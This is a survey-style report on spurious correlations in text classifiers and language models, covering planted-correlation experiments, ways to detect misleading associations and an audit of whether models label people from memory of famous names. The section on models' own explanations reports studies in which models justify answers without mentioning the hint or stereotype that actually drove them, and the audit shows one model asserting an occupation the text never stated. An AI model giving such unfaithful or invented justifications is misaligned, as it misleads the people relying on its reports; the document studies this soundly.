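These models answered questions from memory and had no text to classify, so the experiment is evidence about confidence and abstention, not about how a model weighs an association against a review. It resembles the plain smart lock case in one way, since the model has no information about an unknown person and has to rely on a general pattern.

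### Sentence patterns and subjects

Grammar can mislead a model, as a topic or a name can. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a link between the grammar of a sentence and its subject domain, such as places or creative works. In their introductory example, a model that has learned to connect the sentence pattern of "Where is Paris located?" with countries may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

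The experiment used pairs of related things from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country, and a sentence pattern for each type of relation. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 types of relation in four domains. The fine-tuned models were three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In the test, the models had to complete the pairs in sentences that used the training wording, reversed its meaning, paraphrased it with different grammar, or used a pattern from another domain. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions trained to follow instructions.

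| Parameters | Training wording | Meaning reversed | Paraphrase | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the sentence pattern came from another domain. Reversing the meaning made almost no difference as long as the grammar stayed the same.

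The link between grammar and domain may not explain the whole drop at every model size. The smallest model also did badly on paraphrases, so unfamiliar wording of any kind could explain most of its drop. The largest model handled paraphrases but still failed with another domain's pattern, which is better evidence that it had tied the grammar to the domain. The opening example is also unusual. When Shaib and colleagues filled the original patterns with random words, accuracy was only 13% to 24%.

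The design also makes the link hard to avoid. The researchers removed other clues by writing sentences that claim only a vague association, such as that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. Apart from the name itself, the pattern is then the model's only clue to which fact the researchers want, so relying on it is a sensible use of the training data. A firm faces a comparable risk if its reviews share a style with another kind of text, because a review written like a complaint could get a complaint's label.

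### Code, prose and language

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which feature was the right one and which was misleading. Often both features predict the answer perfectly in the training examples, so the examples are consistent with either choice. In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two categories, named only X and Y. Every passage in X was computer code with Spanish text, and every passage in Y was English prose. The researchers meant to teach the difference between code and prose, but when they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

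They went on to pair up 37 features, including tone, jargon, medical topics and false claims, and trained 1,326 such classifiers. The results were orderly enough for a rating system like the one used for chess players. Each feature *A* gets a strength *s*, and the model's average preference for following *A* over *B*, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), is roughly

$$s_A - s_B.$$

Feature strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted which feature would win in a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. The weakest included whether a passage was false and whether its advice was harmful, both of which take some understanding to judge.

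Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model more likely to use it. In the original example, an instruction to distinguish code from prose was enough. This is encouraging for codebooks, since a definition specifies which of several possible features matters, and it is another reason to be wary of a classifier that learned its categories only from labelled examples. The work was exploratory. AI agents carried out most of it and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the broad pattern is more dependable than any single figure.

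### The dispute over statistical generative classifiers

If the problem lies in how a classifier learns, a different kind of classifier might avoid it. Li and colleagues claim this about generative classifiers in the older, statistical sense, which model what the texts of each class look like.

The argument starts from what each kind of classifier needs to learn. Suppose a misleading feature goes with the right answer in 90% of the training examples. A discriminative classifier can use that feature to get those examples right, after which they do little to make it learn anything else. It may then memorise the exceptions. A statistical generative classifier has to predict the entire input, so it must learn the relevant features as well as the misleading one.

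Of their five datasets, Li and colleagues found the largest gain on photographs of birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy in the worst group was 79.4% for the statistical generative classifier and 32.2% for the standard discriminative one. On the online comments, the only text dataset, the gain of about 8 points mentioned earlier shrinks to 3.3 points when the generative classifier is compared with the best of three discriminative methods designed to resist misleading features. The text models were small, with 15 million and 42 million parameters.

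Even in their own analysis, neither generative nor discriminative classifiers were always better. In a simplified setting with normally distributed data, they compared linear discriminant analysis, which is generative in the statistical sense, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. Which method did better depended on how strong the misleading feature was and how much the irrelevant features varied.

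Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, dispute that the claim holds for text. They object that most of the evidence comes from images, and that earlier comparisons often changed the model's architecture as well as the kind of classifier. Linear discriminant analysis also has an unfair advantage when the data match its assumptions exactly, because it can then compute its answer directly, while logistic regression has to approximate it step by step.

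Their main experiment therefore trains two small neural networks of almost the same size in the same way on artificial data. The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters, and the statistical generative network, of a type called MADE, has 18,440. Each example has a class *y*, which is +1 or −1, and a misleading attribute *a* that equals *y* with probability 0.9. The networks' inputs are one number that depends on *y*, one that depends on *a*, and several random ones. In the harder test, the researchers removed the misleading feature.

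The discriminative network did better in this experiment, overall and in the worst group, whether training data were scarce or plentiful. The MADE network's accuracy fell almost to chance as the researchers added more random numbers, because it had to model those too. The same comparison with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, gave the same result.

Kasa and colleagues explain this by turning the earlier argument around. A statistical generative classifier learns everything that is typical of a class, including the misleading feature. An example that lacks the feature then looks improbable for its true class. Both arguments are plausible, and Bayes' rule explains why neither settles the matter. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the two kinds of classifier would arrive at the same probabilities. Both would use the misleading feature, because it really is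 informative in the training data. In Kasa and colleagues' data, where the classes are equally common, knowing that *a* is +1 multiplies the odds of class +1 by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9.$$

Any further difference comes from limited data, the training procedure or a model that doesn't fit the data. A poor fit may have hurt the MADE network. Within one class, the misleading number falls into a large cluster and a small one on the opposite side, but the network models each number with a single bell curve, which can't represent two clusters. If the clusters are narrow, the best-fitting bell curves turn the factor of 9 into about 85. The transformer version has the same limitation. So the experiment shows that this statistical generative classifier relied too much on the misleading feature, but a more flexible one might not have.

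Kasa and colleagues also planted a link between style and opinion in real text. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the opinion. In the training data, they varied how strongly slang was linked to positive reviews and Shakespearean English to negative ones, from no link (a 50/50 split) to a strong one (90/10). At test time, the style was random. They compared BERT, a discriminative model with about 110 million parameters, with GPT-2, which has about 137 million. They used GPT-2 as a statistical generative classifier by scoring each review once per label.

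GPT-2 was less accurate than BERT in the worst group at every strength of the link, and the gap widened as the link got stronger. At 90/10, GPT-2's accuracy in that group was close to zero and BERT's was about 27%. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the same test if the styles were evenly mixed, because each of the four combinations of opinion and style would make up about a quarter of the reviews, and a model that failed completely on one of them could get at most 75% right. The 90% presumably comes from reviews in which the link still held.

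Finally, they returned to the online comments that Li and colleagues had used. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and the misleading features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. This time they added a third kind of classifier, which they call pseudo-generative. It learns to predict the whole text followed by its label, and classifies a comment by predicting the label that follows it. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

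| Model | 30 million parameters, from scratch | 120 million parameters, from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, comment scored once per label | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label predicted after the comment | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The statistical generative classifier comes last in every column, the reverse of Li and colleagues' result on the same collection. How each team chose its final models may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues selected models by their average accuracy over the two classes, which favours a model that catches the rare toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used a measure that weights each class by its size, so the far more common harmless comments count for more. A model that labels more comments toxic will usually do better on the hardest toxic ones and worse overall, as in Li and colleagues'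 results.

Kasa and colleagues also stress that a smaller statistical generative model, with 3.3 million parameters, scored 0% in the worst group. A model that called every comment harmless would get the same overall accuracy, 88.6%, and the same other reported score. The result therefore reflects a failure to learn the task and is not evidence that the model relied on mentions of particular groups. The text experiments also used a single random seed, and BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the kind of classifier.

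On balance, the Amazon results are a good reason not to expect statistical generative classifiers to avoid misleading features in text, but they don't show that these classifiers are generally worse.

Neither paper tested a prompted language model. The classifiers in both papers learned the task from thousands of labelled examples, which contained the misleading feature. A chatbot that labels reviews from a codebook may never have seen labels for this task, and any misleading link comes from its earlier training. The pseudo-generative classifier is the most similar in form to a prompted model, because it reads the text and then predicts the label. It had the best worst-group accuracy of the three classifiers in two columns of the table and the second best in the other, but it had also trained on the labelled comments. Kasa and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models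 that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

### From planted links to natural ones

Planting a correlation can establish cause because the researchers control its location and strength. When they create an association between ambiance and high scores by discarding reviews, it can't be explained by an ambiguous codebook or by restaurants that really are better. The method can't establish how strongly the associations in a web-scale corpus affect a model trained on trillions of words.

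Correlations in natural text would probably have a weaker effect than the planted ones. The planted links were usually very strong and sometimes had no exceptions, whereas a model would often see "smart lock" in natural text without any discussion of noise. Fine-tuning also puts the link in the last examples a model learns from and ties it directly to the answer, while a web page that mentions locks and noise monitors doesn't link them to a review's label. Developers also later train their models on many other tasks, some of which should teach them to answer from the text they are given.

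A naturally occurring correlation might appear in millions of pages instead of 2,019 reviews, and no one has filtered the data to make the right answer stand out. Experiments on small models can't determine which of these differences from a planted correlation matters most.

Zhou and colleagues also found bias from correlations that nobody had planted. Before they filtered any data, DistilBERT trained on ordinary review collections had a bias of 12.1 points for music in film reviews and 11.6 points for style in shoe reviews, because reviews that mention these subjects tend to be positive. Natural imbalances in the labelled examples that a classifier learns from can therefore be as harmful as planted ones.

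The evidence on large finished models is less direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models short factual questions. They used Wikipedia to estimate how closely the names in each question were associated with the names in the model's most common answer. With *Q* as the set of articles that mention the former and *R* as the set that mention the latter, the measure is the share of articles containing either that contain both:

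$$J = \frac{|Q \cap R|}{|Q \cup R|}$$

The higher this number, the more confident the models were and the more often they repeated the same answer over ten attempts. On the two smaller models, methods for detecting wrong answers also worked less well, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations, as we would expect from the surname experiment. But names that often appear together may also belong to better-known subjects, and a model could be more confident about those for other reasons. No one varied the associations to test this.

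Shaib and colleagues looked for natural links between wording and task in models that had already been trained. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time when the prompt closely resembled the wording used for that task in a well-known training collection. With wording taken from other tasks, its accuracy was 48%. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, scored 33% in both cases. On a second task, judging how two sentences relate, Maverick's accuracy dropped only from 84% to 81%. Accuracy may also have dropped simply because wording from another task is a worse way to ask the question.

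Zhou and colleagues planted the correlation in the prompt itself, which makes their experiment the closest to everyday use. They gave GPT-3.5 labelled examples in which every text that mentioned a concept had one label and every text that didn't had the other. The model's answers were more biased than with a balanced set of examples, even though no training took place. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. A rental firm can easily create such a correlation by accident, for example if the only two reviews labelled "noise" in its prompt both mention a smart lock.

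## Searching the data and the model for spurious associations

Researchers who plant a correlation in an experiment know which feature to test, but a rental firm with 10,000 labelled reviews doesn't know whether its model has associated "noise" with locks, balconies or something nobody would think of. Several methods can list possible spurious associations without anyone naming one first. The simplest need only the texts and their labels. Others also need the correct answers, access to a model's internals or the text it was trained on.

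### Words that predict a label

The oldest method counts how often each word appears with each label and ranks the words by how strongly they predict it. It became well known through natural language inference, the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

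Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, against 34% for always choosing the most common label, although a hypothesis without its premise should give little indication of the label. They then ranked words by pointwise mutual information with each label, after adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the ranking. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were all associated with contradiction, apparently because the workers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, and many of the photos showed dogs, so a worker could contradict those captions by writing about a cat instead.

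For two-word phrases, Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a score that also takes account of frequency:

$$\text{score}(w, l) = \log\big(\text{count}(w, l)\big) \times \log \frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

The score is the logarithm of the number of times a phrase appears with a label, multiplied by the pointwise mutual information of the two. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always with "contradiction". About a third of all pairs have that label, so with natural logarithms the score is about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2, the highest of any phrase for that label. "In the" appears 33,127 times, 42% of them with "contradiction", and scores about 2.2. An older version of the measure uses the raw count instead of its logarithm and ranks "in the" first.

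A ranking doesn't show which associations could be due to chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for that:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those with the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference, which is one third in SNLI. With 28,000 words to test, chance is an unlikely explanation only when *z* is about 5 or more. "Nobody is" has a *z* of about 60 and "in the" about 33. Both associations are real, but only the first is strong enough to predict the label reliably.

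Weak associations still matter, because models learn them too. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models inputs containing a single word. On average, the models gave a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, when the word had a high *z* for that label than when it had a low *z*.

### The same table for the firm's reviews

The firm can build this table from its model's own labels instead of human ones. The table then describes what the model does. Since "noise" is a rare label, *p*₀ should be the share of all reviews that get it, which is how *CKBP v2* (2023) set the baseline in checking a collection of commonsense statements. Suppose the model gives "noise" to 6% of the 10,000 reviews. With invented counts, part of the table might look like this:

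| Phrase | Reviews containing it | Share labelled "noise" | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| loud | 400 | 90% | 71 |
| smart lock | 200 | 30% | 14 |
| street | 500 | 20% | 13 |
| kitchen | 2,000 | 6% | 0 |

If the firm tests 5,000 phrases, the threshold is about 4.6. "Smart lock" easily exceeds it, but so do "loud" and "street", and the test can't distinguish a good reason for the label from a bad one. The association with smart locks may also have an innocent explanation, since flats with them may tend to be in city centres, where guests really do complain about noise more often.

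To settle that question, the firm makes a second table, using labels from human coders for the 200 reviews that mention a smart lock. If the coders also find noise in 30% of them, guests in those flats are writing about noise, but if they find it in 6%, the model is adding the label. Reading the 60 reviews that got the label would be quicker, and would also show whether guests were complaining about the locks beeping.

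### Predictive words that are legitimate

Researchers disagree about when a predictive word counts as spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view. They argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label at all, because a competent reader judges the whole sentence. Their example is the word "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews but can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that using such words helps if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

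By that standard "loud" would be a spurious predictor of "noise". That is too strict for the firm, which wants to know whether the text supports the label, and "loud" usually helps to support it. The practical problem is that legitimate words fill the top of the list. In *UNMASK*, a paper on automating the search, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ranked single words by their association with toxicity in the online comments that Li and colleagues had used. The top ten were all insults. None referred to a social group, though such references are the known misleading feature in those comments.

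One method starts with a language model that reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern can therefore be more complex than a single word, such as a negation in the hypothesis. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then discard patterns that don't reliably predict a label. To check whether a trained classifier uses a remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove it while keeping their meaning, and a second model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

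On the comments, this search found patterns naming six of the eight groups. On a successor to SNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on only six. Neither used the tenth, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. Word counts alone therefore can't show which of the available patterns a model learned from its data.

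Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same check on opinion words in film reviews. These words predicted the label well, but removing them had almost no effect on BERT, and none of the 13 words and patterns tested counted as exploited. The researchers take this as confirmation that the words are legitimate evidence. The result is partly built into the test, because a rewrite that removes "amazing" and keeps the meaning has to praise the film in some other way. Still, it suggests that if a classifier gives the same label after this kind of rewrite, it was probably responding to the meaning.

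### Groups of texts with many errors

A list of words can miss an association with a whole concept, because each term for the concept, such as "keypad" or "door code", may be too rare to stand out. Other methods look for groups of similar texts that a classifier often misclassifies, whatever words the texts use.

An early example, described by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, needs two things for each text. One is the list of numbers **x**ᵢ in the classifier's last layer before the output, where texts that the classifier treats alike lie close together. The other is the loss ℓᵢ, which is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. The method places a sphere, the spotlight, in the space of these numbers and gives each text a weight that falls from 1 at the centre **μ** to 0 at the edge:

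$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

It then adjusts the centre and the width, set by τ, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\mu},\, \tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

The minimum total weight *S* prevents the spotlight from shrinking onto a few unusual errors. After finding one group, the method discounts the losses it has already covered and searches again. It outputs unnamed groups, which a person has to interpret.

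D'Eon and colleagues tested a small model, trained to tell positive text from negative, on 20,000 Amazon reviews. They struggled to see what the reviews in each group had in common until they listed the words that were unusually frequent there. The first group was in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The second consisted of long reviews of novels. The third mentioned customer service, such as returning a product, and is the closest to the smart lock example because the model rated those reviews as extremely negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were much less informative, since most of them had the wrong reference label.

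For text, d'Eon and colleagues set the spotlight to cover at least 5% of the data because very small ones showed no clear theme. That limit would matter to the firm because only 2% of the invented reviews mention a smart lock. The firm would also need reference labels for all its reviews, and if the human coders made the same mistake as the model, the mistake would not show up as loss.

Later methods mainly try to make the groups easier to interpret. *HiBug2* (2025), which deals with images, distinguishes two approaches. Earlier methods cluster the errors and then try to describe each cluster. Newer ones first tag every example with its attributes and then look for combinations of tags with many errors, so each group already has a description. For the firm's reviews, the tags could be "mentions a lock" or "praises security". A language model could assign them cheaply, but its own associations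 could affect which tags it assigns.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the human work. An algorithm selects errors, concentrating on those it is least certain about, and a person judges whether they belong to the same pattern. In toxicity classification, the algorithm could identify several known groups fairly accurately using membership labels for only 2% to 10% of the examples.

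Most of this research concerns images. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), the few language tasks studied have been simple ones, such as judging sentiment. *CASPER* (2026) notes that EDisa, a recent method, works only with encoder-only models, a type that includes BERT but not the models behind chatbots.

### Reading a classifier's weights

Error groups can appear only if the data include texts on which the association leads to a wrong answer. If every review that mentions a smart lock also complains about noise, a classifier that relies on mentions of locks to detect noise complaints makes no mistakes on those reviews. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called BEE, which avoids this problem by examining what the classifier has learned instead of its errors.

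BEE starts with an embedding model, which converts a text or phrase *c* into a list of numbers *M*(*c*) so that similar meanings get similar lists. A simple classifier takes these numbers as input and has one list of weights **w**ₖ for each class *k*. The weights for the class "noise" start as *M*("noise"), the embedding of the class name. Training on labelled texts then moves them towards whatever features distinguish that class in the data, whether or not they are relevant to it.

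The next step extracts key phrases from the texts. A language model and WordNet, a database of relations between words, remove the phrases that are related to any of the classes. BEE scores each remaining phrase for each class:

$$s_k(c) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} \, \mathbf{w}_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

The score is high when the phrase lies close to the weights of class *k* and far from those of at least one other class. To decide how many phrases to report, the method sorts the scores from highest to lowest and draws a straight line from the first to the last. It cuts off the list where the slightly smoothed curve of scores falls furthest below the line.

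Păduraru and colleagues tried BEE on medical notes about chest X-rays, where the task is to tell whether a note reports a problem. The phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" were associated with the label "no finding", because notes that report a disease name it, whereas clean notes often just say that the examination showed nothing wrong. The classifier labeled one sentence "no finding" even though it said that both examinations had found signs of disease. Adding "chest examination" to every note lowered recall for notes with a problem by 2.2 percentage points, which is a small effect on average, but each added error is a missed disease.

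In a harder test on online comments, the researchers removed every training example that went against the misleading association. The classifier's accuracy in the worst group was 18.6%. Training it to treat the phrases found by BEE as neutral between the classes raised this to 31.3%, whereas doing the same with random unrelated phrases gave 19.1%. So at least some of the phrases BEE found were misleading the classifier.

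The filtering step is the weak point. It can leave in phrases that are truly related to a class. The phrases reported for offensive comments include "hate" and "troll", which many people would call good evidence that a comment is offensive. It can also remove phrases that should be checked. BEE discards phrases that are related to any class, and a smart lock is related to "security", so BEE could discard the phrase before anyone checked its link with "noise". To avoid this, the firm would have to filter the phrases separately for each class.

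BEE also reveals little about associations from pretraining. Păduraru and colleagues think the associations they found come more from the labelled data than from the embedding model. The firm could apply BEE to a chatbot's labels by training the simple classifier to imitate them, but it would then be examining that classifier's weights rather than the chatbot's.

### Features inside a language model

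Large language models have no list of weights for "noise" that someone could read. They represent each token as a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one in which very few entries are above zero. Each entry is called a feature and ideally represents one concept that a person can recognise.

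Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a version of BERT that sorts news articles into four subjects. Their autoencoder turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which eight are active. For each feature, their tool collects the articles that activate it and calculates the share in which the model mistook one given subject for another. An analyst can sort the features by this share. In the firm's case, the analyst would sort by the share of reviews that the model labelled "noise" and human coders didn't, then look for a feature that responds to locks.

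Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the ranking useful but had doubts about the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others responded differently when a student typed in a similar text. The short snippets on the screen often didn't show whether the model or the reference label was wrong.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the features to study data and not the model that contains them. One open model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads every text, and its autoencoder marks which of about 61,500 described features are present. This works on any collection of texts, including the labels and answers of a closed model. To find surprising associations, they look for pairs of features that often occur together but have descriptions with unrelated meanings. The measure is pointwise mutual information divided by its maximum:

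$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x, y)}{-\log P(x, y)}$$

The association score equals 1 when two features always occur together. In a test with planted correlations, the method found patterns present in only ten of 1,000 texts, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only some of the time. In real online comments, the method found that offensive language tends to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion.

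One of their settings was a cut-off of 0.6. In the invented corpus used earlier, "smart lock" and noise appeared together 11 times as often as expected by chance, but the measure is only 0.46. An association can therefore be strong enough to mislead a model and still fall below a cut-off that keeps the list short enough to read.

Lowering the threshold produces more false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that, with thousands of features, many will seem related to any target by chance alone. If 61,500 unrelated features each have a 1% chance of passing a test, about 615 will pass. Feature descriptions can also be misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features that seemed to represent reasoning are better explained as responses to wording that often accompanies reasoning. A feature described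 as "home security" might likewise respond to the style of product advertisements.

### The model's own explanation

Asking the model why it chose "noise" would be much easier, but there is considerable evidence that its answer, which will usually sound sensible, may leave out the real cause. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Turpin and colleagues in which models answered questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. The models often justified a stereotyped answer step by step without mentioning the feature that had influenced it. Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which such models seldom mentioned a hint in the prompt, even when it had clearly changed their answer.

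*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that these explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also questions the usual ways of testing them, partly because a model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the firm might get an explanation for a label the model wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

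*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable and proposes treating an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose the model explains the label "noise" by writing that smart locks often beep. An observer would then expect the same label for other reviews that mention a smart lock, but not for a review that praises a doorman. The firm can check both predictions. If they hold, the explanation was useful, regardless of how the model produced it.

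An explanation can also show that a label is unsupported without revealing its cause. If the model writes that the guest complained about sound, the firm can see from the review that this is false and the label is wrong, but it still doesn't know that the mention of the lock caused the error. Stated reasons are best treated as suggestions for what to look up in the table of words.

### Counting in the pretraining corpus

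None of these methods shows where a model learned an association. Finding that out requires searching the model's training text, which is possible for a few open models. The main tool is Infini-gram, an index that counts how often an exact sequence of tokens appears in a corpus. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used it to search the training corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, at about 30 milliseconds per query.

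Such counts are minimums. The search counts only exact matches, including punctuation and line breaks, so "smart-lock" doesn't count towards "smart lock". The index also lacks the text from a short final stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. A count of zero may only mean that the query failed, so the researchers began every batch with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which they knew were in the corpus.

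The index can also count how often two phrases occur near each other, but the phrases may not have appeared together in training, because developers cut documents into sequences of a fixed length. On a long page for hosts, the paragraph about locks and the one about noise monitors could end up in different sequences. For this reason, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts pairs within OLMo's actual training sequences.

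A high count is still weak evidence that it caused a particular answer. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how far counts alone could go on 719 medical exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4o extracted the main symptoms from each question. Infini-gram then counted how often each symptom appeared within 1,000 tokens of each possible diagnosis in Dolma, the corpus used to train an earlier OLMo model. They combined the counts with naive Bayes, a generative classifier in the older, statistical sense. For a diagnosis *d* and *k* symptoms, the score is

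$$S_d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log C(d, x_i) - (k - 1) \log C(d),$$

where *C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) is the number of times the diagnosis and symptom *i* appear together and *C*(*d*) is the number of times the diagnosis appears at all. (They also add a tiny constant to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

With five options per question, this method was right 46.7% of the time, and the OLMo model trained on the same text was right 44.1% of the time. Despite their similar accuracy, both were right on only 24.8% of the questions, not far above the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The model evidently reached many of its answers without using the same associations as the method.

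Researchers can't even count associations in the training data of the models that most firms use, because the developers don't publish their corpora or weights. Researchers sometimes search a public collection of web pages instead, as *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) did for multilingual models. This can show whether an association is common on the web, but not whether it remained after a developer filtered the training data.

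Few studies trace an error back to particular training text. Jiang and colleagues give one of the clearest examples of tracing any model habit this way, though theirs doesn't involve labels. In 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model, they noticed that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to write this sentence, even in answer to some programming questions that had several parts and involved a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never wrote it.

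That case was unusually easy because the sentence is distinctive and came from a fine-tuning collection that anyone can download. A link between locks and noise would be scattered across a pretraining corpus of trillions of words. The direct test would be to remove the pages that mention both, retrain the model and see whether it still assigns the label. Researchers can afford to do this for small models, but hardly for the ones that firms use.

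## Audits in which the text gives no answer

Anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can test it for bias without seeing its training data. The tester writes the texts and decides what each one mentions, so the correct labels are certain. If a text leaves out a subject, any category the model gives for that subject must rest on something other than what the text reports.

Wang and Song built an audit of this kind around famous names to test whether models base their labels on what a text says about a person or on what they learned in training about someone with that name.

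### Famous names and their controls

The audit began with the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views between October 2025 and October 2026. Removing five entries that weren't individual people left 995. Of these, 382 worked in film and television, 229 in sport, 147 in music and 123 in politics. Each person's occupation, country of residence, age and gender came from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. These details are the "memory labels", which a model could give without reading the text.

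Each famous name had up to four control names, 3,906 in all. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name matched on region and gender. Wang and Song dropped controls that belonged to notable people. They put each famous name and its controls into the same texts, so if the famous name gets a label that its controls don't, the model's knowledge of that person is the likely cause.

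Some texts contradicted the famous person's attributes, either openly ("a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada") or through clues such as a birth year and a habit of fixing leaking pipes. Others stated the true attributes, and the rest mentioned none of them.

One of the texts is about someone who has recently joined a community choir and practises every evening. Friends describe the person as patient and good-humoured. The prompt limits the model to information that the text "states or clearly implies", and it offers 16 occupations, six countries, five age brackets and four genders, plus "cannot_determine" in each list. Singing in a community choir isn't a job, and the text doesn't indicate country, age or gender either, so the model should choose "cannot_determine" for all four. Suppose the choir member has the name of a famous singer and the model answers "entertainment" for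 occupation. The mention of a choir could also have led to that answer, but then the text would get the same label with the synthetic name. If it gets that label only with the famous name, the model has used information about the singer from outside the text.

The audit covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with 121,594 different prompts for each. Wang and Song explored the results for 300 of the groups, settled on their predictions, and then tested those predictions on the other 695.

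### Contradiction and silence

When given only the names, Claude recognised 92.7% of the famous people on the list, Luna 98.5% and Gemini 98.8%, so prior knowledge about these people could have biased all three models' classifications.

When the text contradicted what the models remembered about a famous person, none of them gave the remembered label. For example, they classified a plumber with a film star's name as a plumber. When the text only hinted at the occupation, Claude got 93.9% right, and none of its wrong answers was the famous person's occupation.

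When the text gave no answer, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot_determine" every time for occupation, age bracket and country. For famous names, Luna gave the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time, the remembered age bracket 14.9% of the time and the remembered country 6.8% of the time. It never gave these labels for synthetic names. One text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Luna chose entertainment as her occupation and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text doesn't mention her occupation.

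Names that shared only a first name or a surname with a celebrity had no effect, and near misses had an effect in about 1% of cases. This is good evidence that Luna was recalling particular people. Wang and Song also report that the effect on occupation was 17.2 points for the 947 people Luna had recognised and zero for 14 it hadn't, but 14 people are too few to add much evidence. Even if the true rate for them were also 17%, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no effect.

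Models behave differently when a text contradicts an association than when it gives no answer, which fits the theory that evidence in the text, if there is any, outweighs the association. In the restaurant experiment, models often followed the planted association even when the text contradicted it, but they had only just learned that association.

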